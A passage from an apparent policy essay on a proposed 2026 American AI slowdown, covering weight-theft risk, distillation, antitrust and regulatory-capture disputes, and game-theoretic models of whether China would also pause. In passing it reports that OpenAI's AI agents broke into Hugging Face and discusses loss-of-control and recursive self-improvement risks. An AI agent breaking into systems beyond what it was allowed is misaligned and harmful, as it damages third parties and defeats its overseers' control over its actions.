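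Public evidence from 2026 suggests that the leading laboratories are below level 4, though it doesn't establish each one's exact level. This evidence includes Parrack's judgement that they are not on track to secure themselves against a state, and the amount of security work Anthropic was still doing during its six-week delay.

Outside oversight adds another security risk. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside every frontier company, but a foreign agency could recruit or hack each additional person with access. Toner replies that the public mostly needs to know about test results, safety measures and the use of AI in research, which overlap little with the secrets worth stealing. Auditors can also work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, which would let them check a slowdown without holding a copy of the weights.

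### How a slowdown affects security

A slowdown gives engineers time to improve security before they build a model that is even more worth stealing. It also makes strict security easier to accept, because restricted clusters and extra approvals slow researchers down, which matters less to a company that has chosen to go slowly.

But during a pause, the best existing model stays the best for longer. A thief who steals it has the most capable model in the world until somebody builds a better one, which in a race might take the leader only a few months.

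Suppose, for illustration, that China has a 4% chance each month of stealing the weights of the leading American model. Over a six-month pause, the chance of theft is 22%. If engineers use the first three months to reduce the monthly risk to 1%, the chance over the whole pause falls to 14%. Over the following year, when the company has a stronger model, the chance is 11% instead of 39%.

The later benefit is larger because the improvement lasts. A company that raced could in principle make the same improvements, so only work that would otherwise have come later or not at all counts as a benefit of the slowdown, such as Anthropic's transfer of engineers from capabilities to security. Six months is probably enough for many of the immediate repairs RAND recommended, but not to reach level 5.

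### The same pause in three situations

Gan's equations can show how much these protections matter during a complete six-month halt. As before, the United States starts six months ahead, a gap of 100 points, and normally advances 16.7 points a month.

The calculation assumes that half of China's learning comes from distillation. The Institute for Progress estimate suggests that most of it does, while Toner doubts that distillation is even the main reason China keeps up. The table also includes two cases for China, because its own research may be stronger than Gan assumes. If distillation continued, China would need 12 months to catch up with a halted United States in one case and nine months in the other.

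| During the pause | American lead at the end, if catching up takes 12 months | American lead at the end, if catching up takes nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation continues | 31 points | 24 points |
| Distillation stops on the first day | 50 points | 39 points |
| China steals the best weights on the first day | −20 points | −42 points |

If distillation continues, the United States keeps only a quarter to a third of its lead. It could still extend the pause by another six months against the weaker follower, or three months against the stronger one, before China caught up.

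Blocking distillation leaves a lead that is 15 to 19 points larger. The weaker follower would then need 10 more months to catch up instead of six, and the stronger one about five instead of three. Safeguards that stopped only half of the distillation would leave a lead of about 40 points over the weaker follower. Chinese companies would still have the answers they had saved, so a block that began with the pause would probably produce a result between the first two rows.

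Blocking distillation well before a pause would help more. If American companies blocked it a year before pausing and kept developing AI at full speed in the meantime, their lead over the weaker follower would grow to about 155 points, or nine months. After a six-month pause, they would still be 87 points ahead. A government that wants the option of a long pause therefore has a reason to deal with distillation now, even if it hasn't decided whether to slow down.

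A theft on the first day would wipe out the whole lead. China would then advance through its own research while American companies stood still. After six months, China would be 20 points ahead in the weaker-follower case and 42 in the stronger. Back at full speed, American companies would need about six weeks to catch up in the first case and more than four months in the second. These figures leave out any help the stolen model gave Chinese research, which could put China further ahead.

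The United States would still have more chips. With a sixteenth of the compute, China could run roughly a sixteenth as many copies of the same model, so its researchers and hackers would have much less AI labour. This would limit the damage from work that needs many copies, but one copy may be enough to find a serious flaw in a power company's software.

If American companies had not paused, they would have been 55 points ahead of the weaker follower six months after the same theft, because they would have started rebuilding their lead at once. A company that discovered the theft could end its pause and start rebuilding its lead too. If it found out after one month and could return to full speed immediately, it would pass the weaker follower after about eight days and the stronger one after about three weeks. But copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the company might not discover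 the theft until a Chinese model appeared that closely resembled its own.

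## The slowdown as industrial policy

Blocking distillation and restricting chip sales would help the United States keep its lead during a slowdown. Both measures would also protect American AI companies from Chinese competitors, which is one reason critics call the plan industrial policy.

Most safety rules affect which companies and industries grow, as industrial policy does. Crash tests cost a small carmaker more per car than a large one, but few people call them industrial policy, because a government that cared only about safety would want them anyway. The term "industrial policy" fits a slowdown better if its rules make sense mainly as a way to help particular companies.

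Private collusion differs from industrial policy because the state plays no part in it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how American antitrust law would treat a pause. A company can lawfully pause by itself because the relevant law covers only agreements. Competitors that agree to pause together may be breaking the ban on restricting output. If Congress orders them to pause, they are obeying the law rather than conspiring, and only this case could be industrial policy.

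Motives are hard to observe, so it helps to ask three questions about any proposed rule:

1. Who pays for it?
2. Who gains from it commercially?
3. Does it apply because of the danger a model poses, or because of who made the model?

The answers vary a lot between the measures in this debate.

| Measure | Who pays most | Who gains commercially | What decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
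| Speed limit of 60 to 90 days | Companies with the newest models | Possibly companies just behind them | Capability |
| Compulsory outside testing | Small developers, relative to revenue | Large developers | Usually training compute |
| Chip export controls | Chipmakers and Chinese developers | American model developers, Huawei | The chip and the buyer's country |
| Distillation restrictions | Chinese developers | American model developers | How a company trained its model |
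| Ban on Chinese open-weight models | Americans who use them | American model developers | The developer's country |
| The June order to Anthropic | Anthropic | Its competitors | The company's name |

The June order does worst on the third question. The Commerce Department restricted one company's models, although Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, add that, according to reports, White House officials also urged OpenAI to give its upcoming model only a limited release. Each restriction lasted a matter of weeks and ended after informal negotiations. A company negotiating informally to end a restriction has a reason to please the president as well as to make its model safer.

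### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests. On 30 November, hours after Amodei proposed his five principles for legislation, David Sacks accused him of seeking it. Sacks said the proposals would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that makers of small custom models could not, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that compulsory testing would drive small open-model developers out of the market and leave their customers dependent on companies like Anthropic.

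Fixed costs do favour large companies. Suppose that testing and audits cost a developer $20 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that rate, it would spend about 0.03% of its annual revenue on testing and audits, while a developer with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 40%.

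The number of small developers that would have to pay depends on where Congress sets the threshold. A draft federal bill leaked in October sets it at 10²⁵ training operations. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that outside evaluators would grade the most powerful models every 180 days and that a federal court could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The draft does not name Anthropic, and Rijo could not confirm who wrote it. But on the same day, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had promised to change it.

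Sacks says the 10²⁵-operation threshold is about 100 times too low because leading models take roughly 10²⁷ operations to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A run of 10²⁵ operations would take about seven million H200 chip-hours at 40% of the chip's top speed. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that costs about $21 million, which many startups can raise. The draft also counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so a startup that adapted someone else's large model might cross the threshold with little training of its own, depending on how regulators read the definition.

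Sacks is probably right about the draft, but his objection is narrower than the word "capture" suggests. In an October post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies." Amodei has also argued repeatedly that regulation should spare small companies away from the frontier, as an article in Lawfare notes. If both men mean this, they disagree mainly about the numerical threshold for counting as a frontier company.

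A higher compute threshold exempts most startups but can also miss frontier models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At the same rental price, such a run costs about $210 million, so few startups would have to comply. But Kaplan's December disclosure shows that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier this year used less compute than the bill's threshold. Another company could build an equally capable model without being covered by the law. As algorithms improve, any fixed compute threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models.

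The charge of regulatory capture is also much stronger against compulsory testing than against the speed limit. Under the speed limit, a company must wait 90 days before using its new model for research. It loses more from the wait if its model is better and its research budget is larger, while a startup that makes small custom models is unaffected.

According to Stanciuc's report, some safety advocates attacked the leaked draft for the opposite reason, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The draft would also prevent states from imposing their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation. Large developers would gain because they could follow one federal law instead of several state laws, some possibly stricter. The ban on state rules is better evidence of a company writing rules to suit itself than the 10²⁵ threshold is, because a rule that burdened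 startups would bind Anthropic too.

### The timing of Anthropic's listing

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, when investors expected Anthropic to sell shares to the public within weeks. The company did so in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A suspicious investor could suspect that Amodei was advertising the power of a model by warning of its dangers, and that he wanted limits on competitors to protect the lead investors were paying for.

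The financial motive is large enough to take seriously. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Most of the founders' shares are locked up for up to a year, which makes it harder for them to profit quickly from a temporary scare, but the company received the proceeds of the offering immediately.

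The timing is still weak evidence. Anthropic proposed compulsory testing in June, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) already predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. A call to slow down can also deter investors. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* noted before the listing that slower development might save billions in training costs but also let rivals catch up.

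Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Almost $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, which is about a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic needs to keep growing to meet these commitments, so slowing down alone would be risky, and it has a strong reason to want its competitors to slow down too.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This promise is easier to keep because the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a special share, so public shareholders can't force Anthropic to speed up.

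### What the leaders would lose

When critics allege capture, defenders of pacing reply that the leading companies would bear most of the cost. In his November essay, Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

Anthropic's growth gives a rough idea of what a delay could cost. Its revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters. If all of that growth came from new models and every model arrived six weeks late, revenue at any given time would be about 16% lower, a loss of $2.8 billion in a quarter like the third. Because new customers also buy existing models, the real loss would probably be smaller, unless many customers left for a competitor.

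Each company would lose less if the whole industry slowed down than if it slowed down alone. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every American company slows down equally, none loses customers to another, and all of them may save on training. Customers would wait longer for better models, and challengers would be worse off if the rule kept them behind the leading companies.

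Whether a speed limit protects the leading companies depends on which earlier models regulators use for comparison. Amodei would apply the limit to models substantially more capable than earlier ones. If regulators compare each new model with the best model from any company, a challenger can catch up with the leader without waiting, and the leader loses ground. If they compare it with the same company's last model, every company has to wait, which tends to preserve the current ranking.

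### The antitrust suit and the request for a waiver

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) in a federal court in Northern California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs say that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable. They date most of the agreement to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay.

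The plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination back to the July letter on pacing, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They filed the suit as a proposed class action for subscribers nationwide, so a judge would have to certify the class before the suit could cover other subscribers.

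The plaintiffs' key task is to show an agreement, but executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily agreed to act on it. The plaintiffs also need to show harm, but when they sued, none of the companies had named a model that the plan would delay.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem, and in September he asked the government to mediate between the companies or issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations about security flaws would not let companies set a joint pace, but an exemption broad enough to allow that could also let them agree on when to release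 products.

Antitrust officials were unenthusiastic about an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that let companies share technical information about cyber threats. The statement is a good model for sharing warnings about distillation or rogue agents, but it doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop AI.

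In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought the government should regulate AI development in advance instead of leaving it to the companies. The Chamber chose the experts and did not publish a count, so the results do not show what most antitrust lawyers think.

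Guidance would not stop a suit like the one in September. Agencies use it to tell companies what they will pursue, but private plaintiffs can still sue, and courts can at most treat it as persuasive. Felstead adds that losing defendants could owe three times the damages. The earlier *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warned that fear of such cases may deter companies from cooperation that would clearly reduce risk.

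A law that required the slowdown would largely remove the legal problem, so companies that want to slow down together have a good reason to ask for regulation, whether or not they also want to burden smaller competitors. They asked for the waiver in public, which is evidence against collusion because companies that fix markets usually hide it. But it isn't evidence against regulatory capture, since companies often lobby openly for rules that favour them.

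### Who would get the customers

If American models improved too slowly, customers could switch to Chinese ones, many of which are free to download. Moonshot gave away Kimi K3 in July. It was reportedly the first open model to beat proprietary rivals on a major coding benchmark, according to an article published by CEPA, a Washington think tank.

Chinese companies would not necessarily earn what American companies lost, as ChinaTalk also concludes. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on Claude and switches to Kimi, which it runs on rented American servers for $300,000. Anthropic loses $1 million, the American cloud provider gains $300,000, and the customer saves $700,000. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, may earn nothing. It would earn money if the customer bought access from it directly, but Chinese developers don't have enough chips to serve a large share of Anthropic's customers.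 Because people can also run Alibaba's Qwen models without paying Alibaba, the models' three billion downloads indicate how many people use them but not how much Alibaba earns.

China could still gain influence, because developers who build on Chinese models get used to them. That matters more to a government than to Anthropic's shareholders, who lose the same amount whether a customer's money goes to China or to an American cloud provider.

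The number of customers who leave depends on the kind of slowdown. In the earlier example where catching up takes twice as long as the lead, running at half speed eventually reduces the American advantage from 100 points to 37. Customers would then have less reason to pay extra for an American model.

A release delay would hurt sales sooner. If American companies released nothing new for six months and China learned only from released models, the advantage customers could see would fall from 100 points to 31. That advantage would recover later because Chinese companies would have had less to copy. Delaying releases, the form of restraint that best protects the country's technical lead, could therefore be one of the most expensive for its companies.

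According to CEPA, the White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models to protect American companies from competition. If that was the aim, the ban would be industrial policy by any of the three tests. It would hurt Americans who use the models, benefit American developers, and cover harmless Chinese models but not dangerous American ones. Anthropic opposed the ban and wanted compulsory testing of every sufficiently capable model, wherever it was made and whether or not its weights were open.

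Anthropic's alternative is matched more closely to the danger, but it would not affect all developers equally. Companies that give their models away can't recover the cost of testing directly from customers, as companies that sell access can.

### Chipmakers and model developers

Chip controls also shift profits, because they deny sales to Nvidia and raise costs for the Chinese laboratories that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. The controls that Anthropic supports could cost Nvidia around $10 billion a year, based on its licensed sales to China in the quarter to October.

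The two industries also have different interests in open models. Anyone who downloads one needs chips to run it, so each new user is a possible customer for Nvidia but a lost one for a company that sells access to a closed model. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies signed a letter that opposed a ban on open weights and defended distillation as a technique that every major laboratory uses. The split between the industries isn't complete, however, because OpenAI signed a few days later despite its own complaints about Chinese distillation.

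Chip companies' stakes in Anthropic further complicate the conflict over chip exports. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, which all make or design chips, joined Google, Microsoft and Micron in buying $26 billion of Anthropic shares when it listed. If the seven divided the purchase equally, Nvidia bought about $3.7 billion. A 10% rise in Anthropic's share price would then be worth $370 million to Nvidia, about as much as two weeks of its licensed sales to China. The investment reduces the conflict over exports but probably doesn't remove it. Google's interests are more mixed, since it designs AI chips, competes with Anthropic and owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion.

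Chipmakers also have political influence. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board before it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November. Relaxing export controls to increase Nvidia's sales is as much industrial policy as tightening them to help Anthropic.

### A rule that starts at $500 million

A government could try to spare startups by exempting companies with little revenue. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its duties for large frontier developers begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and the leaked federal draft contains a test at the same figure. The RAISE Act does not slow anyone down, but a law limiting the pace of AI development could use its threshold.

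Such a law would burden the largest companies and help their smaller challengers, the reverse of what Sacks fears. But it would target the danger poorly. A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale has no revenue, and a developer that gives away its weights may have little, yet either could build a model as dangerous as Anthropic's. If a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $210 million, a company could pay for one with investors' money without its revenue ever approaching the threshold. Experiments and failed runs would add to the cost, so few companies could do this, but a safety law has to cover those few.

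The threshold would also discourage growth just below it. If compliance costs $20 million a year and a developer keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, crossing the threshold pays only if it brings at least $50 million a year in new sales. Some developers might stay small. Others might sell to a larger company that already complies, which would leave the industry more concentrated.

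A law could avoid most of this by requiring a short, cheap test, perhaps at public expense, for every new model above a low compute threshold, and applying the costly duties only to models that showed dangerous abilities. Fines or fees could then depend on revenue. Startups would still face some paperwork, and the government would need testers whom both sides trusted. Sacks already disputes METR's independence from Anthropic, according to Bolt.

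### Slowing at home while tightening controls abroad

Amodei's plan to slow AI development at home while keeping export controls looks a lot like what a cartel would ask for. A cartel that limits its own output has to stop outsiders from making up the shortfall, and chip controls and distillation restrictions stop Chinese competitors from doing so.

But a government that cared only about safety would want the same combination, to keep the danger from moving to China, so we can't infer the motive from the combination alone. The details are better evidence, because a cartel and a safety regulator would want different ones.

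A cartel would want to keep Chinese models out of the American market because they could take its customers, whereas a safety regulator would admit any model that passed the same tests as an American one. Anthropic's opposition to the reported White House ban fits the safety motive, although compulsory tests could work like a ban if Chinese developers refused to take them.

A safety regulator and a cartel would also disagree about when the export controls should end. If China accepted limits that outsiders could verify, the regulator would have less need to keep Chinese developers short of chips, while the cartel would want the shortage to continue. Amodei proposes to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". That is consistent with both commercial interest and doubt that China would keep its word.

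The last difference is what companies do with the computing power that a slowdown frees. If they use it to serve more customers, they could earn more than in a race, because they would have more to sell and would spend less on training. If they use it for safety research, they give up that income. A slowdown law would be much less attractive to a cartel if it reserved a minimum share of the freed computing power for safety research, made the companies publish the results and put an expiry date on the foreign controls. These conditions would not weaken the slowdown as a safety measure, provided Congress could renew the controls when they expired.

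## Whether China has reason to slow down too

Most of the calculations so far assume that China keeps going while the United States slows down. If an American slowdown led China to slow down as well, the United States would lose less of its lead and gain more safety. The opposite would happen if it encouraged China to speed up.

### Two games with opposite advice

Two simple games describe the choice each country faces between holding back and racing. In each cell, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff.

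The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that supporters of racing assume:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The second is the trust game, or stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, though each could catch a hare alone:

| | China holds back | China races |
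|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only difference is that in the prisoner's dilemma a country would most like to race alone, while in the trust game it would most like both countries to hold back.

Suppose the United States moves first and China can see what it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, China responds to American restraint by racing, which gets it 4 instead of 3. The United States gets 0, so it would have done better to race and get 2. In the trust game, China responds to restraint with restraint, because that gets it 4 and racing would get it 3. Both countries then get their best result, so the United States does best by slowing down first.

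If neither country can see the other's choice, restraint is risky even in the trust game. With these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) traces both views to earlier work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* modelled a race to the bottom, in which competitors neglect safety to get ahead and are more likely to do so if they know a lot about each other's progress. Katzke and Futerman argued in 2025 that countries are instead in a trust game, because a race makes both a great-power war and a loss of control over AI more likely. Their argument is weaker if the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

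The two countries may also rank the outcomes differently. If the United States most wants mutual restraint but China most wants to race alone, China would race even if the United States held back, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### A model in which only the leader pauses

Roussel and colleagues built a game that includes this mixed case. Two countries compete to build superintelligence, and each either pauses or races. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both countries, while a winner that paused has no such risk. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which 38 to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

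Four variables determine what each country should do:

- Δ (delta) is the capability gap between leader and follower.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled AI, on the same scale. It can be greater than 1, which means that a catastrophe can outweigh anything a country could gain by winning.
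- σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. When it is low, the country that is ahead almost always wins.

Depending on these values, the game has one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the countries do | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both fear a catastrophe much more than losing |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Both prefer a mutual pause but fear pausing alone |
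| Preemption | Both race | Both fear losing more than a catastrophe, especially when they are nearly level |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader is well ahead and the follower does not fear a catastrophe enough |

Subversion is the unilateral slowdown. The formulas in the paper's appendix show why both countries could be acting rationally. Take a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) and a catastrophe twice as bad as winning is good (C = 2). Let the gap be 0.3, which gives the leader a 95% chance of winning if both countries do the same thing. The expected payoffs, with the leader's first, are:

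| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.76, 0.10 |
| Leader races | 0.54, −0.29 | 0.51, −0.26 |

The leader does better by pausing, whether the follower pauses or races. If it pauses while the follower races, its chance of winning falls to 82%, but the chance of a catastrophe falls from 15% to about 3%. The follower, however, does better by racing in either case. Its chance of winning is only 5% in a mutual pause, but 18% if it races while the leader pauses.

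The follower would join the pause if it feared a catastrophe more. It should pause alongside the leader when:

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1

Here s, the chance that a winner that raced keeps control, is 0.85, and P, the leader's chance of winning, is 95%. The threshold is then about 3.9, so a follower would pause if it thought a catastrophe was four times as bad as winning is good. The threshold would fall to 2.5 if losing safely were worth 0.3 rather than nothing, or to 1.9 if the uncertainty were doubled instead.

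A smaller lead changes the result. With W and σ as before, Subversion is possible only if the leader would win at least 79% of the time when both countries make the same choice. If the countries are level, both race when C is below about 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does only when C is above 8.9. Between those values, they are in the trust game.

### What the model leaves out

The example's most important simplification is its definition of a pause. A leader that pauses still builds superintelligence first 82% of the time, so the pause is more like careful development than a complete halt. When the leader pauses and the follower races, the leader loses 0.15 on the capability scale, which is half of its lead. The example therefore provides little support for a long halt that would use up the whole lead.

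The model also leaves out the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. The authors describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one country always wins, even when both pause. In practice, σ measures how hard it is to predict the winner.

Roussel and colleagues list other limits of their model. Each country chooses once between a pause and a race, so it can't choose pacing or respond to what the other does later. The model also assumes that both countries consider a catastrophe equally bad and know how far apart they are in the race. The race ends when one country wins, although the loser might go on to build a dangerous system of its own. Gan's main results depend on a similar assumption about how the race ends, and his figures become much worse without it.

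Even with these gaps, the model helps explain what would make Chinese leaders more likely to pause. They would have to fear a loss of control more or expect to lose less by coming second. The authors argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing, but most of their evidence comes from the United States and its allies, such as American opinion polls and new safety institutes in Britain and South Korea. Showing that this fear is growing in China would require evidence from China.

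### How Beijing received the proposal

Chinese state media treated Amodei's September essay as an attempt at containment. The *Global Times* called it a "Cold War" script for AI. According to HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展*, the newspaper objected that the United States would first cut China off from chips and only then negotiate a joint slowdown. It added that excluding China would make a loss of control over AI more likely.

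Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes a *China Daily* editorial that called the support from Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. But the editorial also supported cooperation between the two countries "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it welcomed the talks their governments had planned.

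Chinese commentators were just as suspicious of the Americans who opposed a slowdown. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported that Chinese experts said both American camps wanted to contain China and were anxious because China was catching up.

State media have reasons to be harsher in public than officials are in private, but advisers with some influence take a similar view. Gao Wen directs a large state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee. On 2 December, two days after Anthropic announced its training delay, he told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wants regulation to make AI systems trustworthy rather than hold the technology back.

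### Signs that China takes the danger seriously

On 14 September, the day the foreign ministry criticised Amodei's essay, a Chinese standards body published an updated AI safety framework. In it, the body warned that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement" and might develop faster than people could anticipate or control, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Amodei gave this danger as a reason for pacing. The passage calls for attention and vigilance but does not call for slower development.

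China's leaders also talk about keeping AI under control. At the White House on 24 September, President Xi said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. He repeated the point when he met Trump in Shenzhen in November. Such statements are easy to make, but Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax ten days before the White House meeting, so Xi was not simply repeating what his host wanted to hear.

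Chinese law already restricts AI companies more than American law does in some respects. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report, describes how China has built AI oversight into its cybersecurity law to regulate public content and system safety. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. These fears give Beijing its own reasons to dislike an AI that nobody controls. But according to the report, Beijing separates domestic regulation from international competition and is unwilling to accept outside limits on development. Rules on chatbot output also do little to slow the training of new models.

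### What Chinese companies are trying to build

Some Chinese companies openly want superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion of investment. Anthropic has promised to spend about 17 times as much, mostly on computing, though the two plans may cover different periods.

The government's aims seem broader. Its 2017 plan set out to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says American fears of losing a race began with that plan. The article argues that the idea of a race misrepresents China's priorities. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States would be slowing down against a rival that wants strong AI for its factories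 and public services and is not yet making an all-out effort to overtake.

That would be only partly reassuring, since Chinese companies keep releasing stronger models whatever their government's final goal is. Many of these are open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. 索 (2026), in *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁*, quotes Wang Yiwei, a professor of international relations at Renmin University, who thinks China should stay with open source but face the security risks. He suggests controlling those risks through new rules and international cooperation rather than slower development.

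### The hotline and the talks

The two governments have begun to cooperate on a small scale. During Xi's state visit in September, they established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

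A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and Washington would need a quick, credible way to explain what had happened. The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor as saying that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that Bessent described the plans again on 10 November without saying whether the channel was working yet.

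The November meeting in Shenzhen went slightly further. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but noted that Trump gave no details.

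None of this commits either country to slow AI development. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. But the talks give both governments a chance to discuss a treaty, and they could make Chinese leaders take the danger more seriously. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If Chinese testers found in their own models the behaviour that OpenAI found in its agents, that would be better evidence of the danger than an American chief executive's essay.

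### Whether tighter controls make restraint less likely

Chinese scholars who write about the controls mostly describe them as a reason for China to become technologically independent. Xiao, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that the controls block some of China's usual ways of acquiring technology but speed up its efforts to build its own. Xiao also thinks that treating AI as a security contest makes cooperation harder but makes talks about military AI and infrastructure more urgent.

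Limits on access to American models cause similar resentment. *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* (胡, 2026), a column in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the June order to Anthropic and the restricted release of an OpenAI model as "America First" under the label of safety. It still calls on the two countries to manage AI's risks together. Delaying releases longer for everyone might cause less offence than shutting out only foreigners.

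The model by Roussel and colleagues gives another reason to expect less restraint. The follower joins a pause once C reaches about 1.6 if the countries are level, but only once it reaches 3.9 if the leader is far enough ahead to win 95% of the time. A follower that will almost certainly come second has little to gain from a mutual pause. Controls that widen the lead therefore make it safer for the United States to pause alone but make China less willing to join.

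The same problem appears in the trust game. If mutual restraint with the chip controls still in place would leave China permanently behind, Chinese leaders might value it at 2.5 instead of 4. They would then prefer to race alone, which is worth 3, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma for them.

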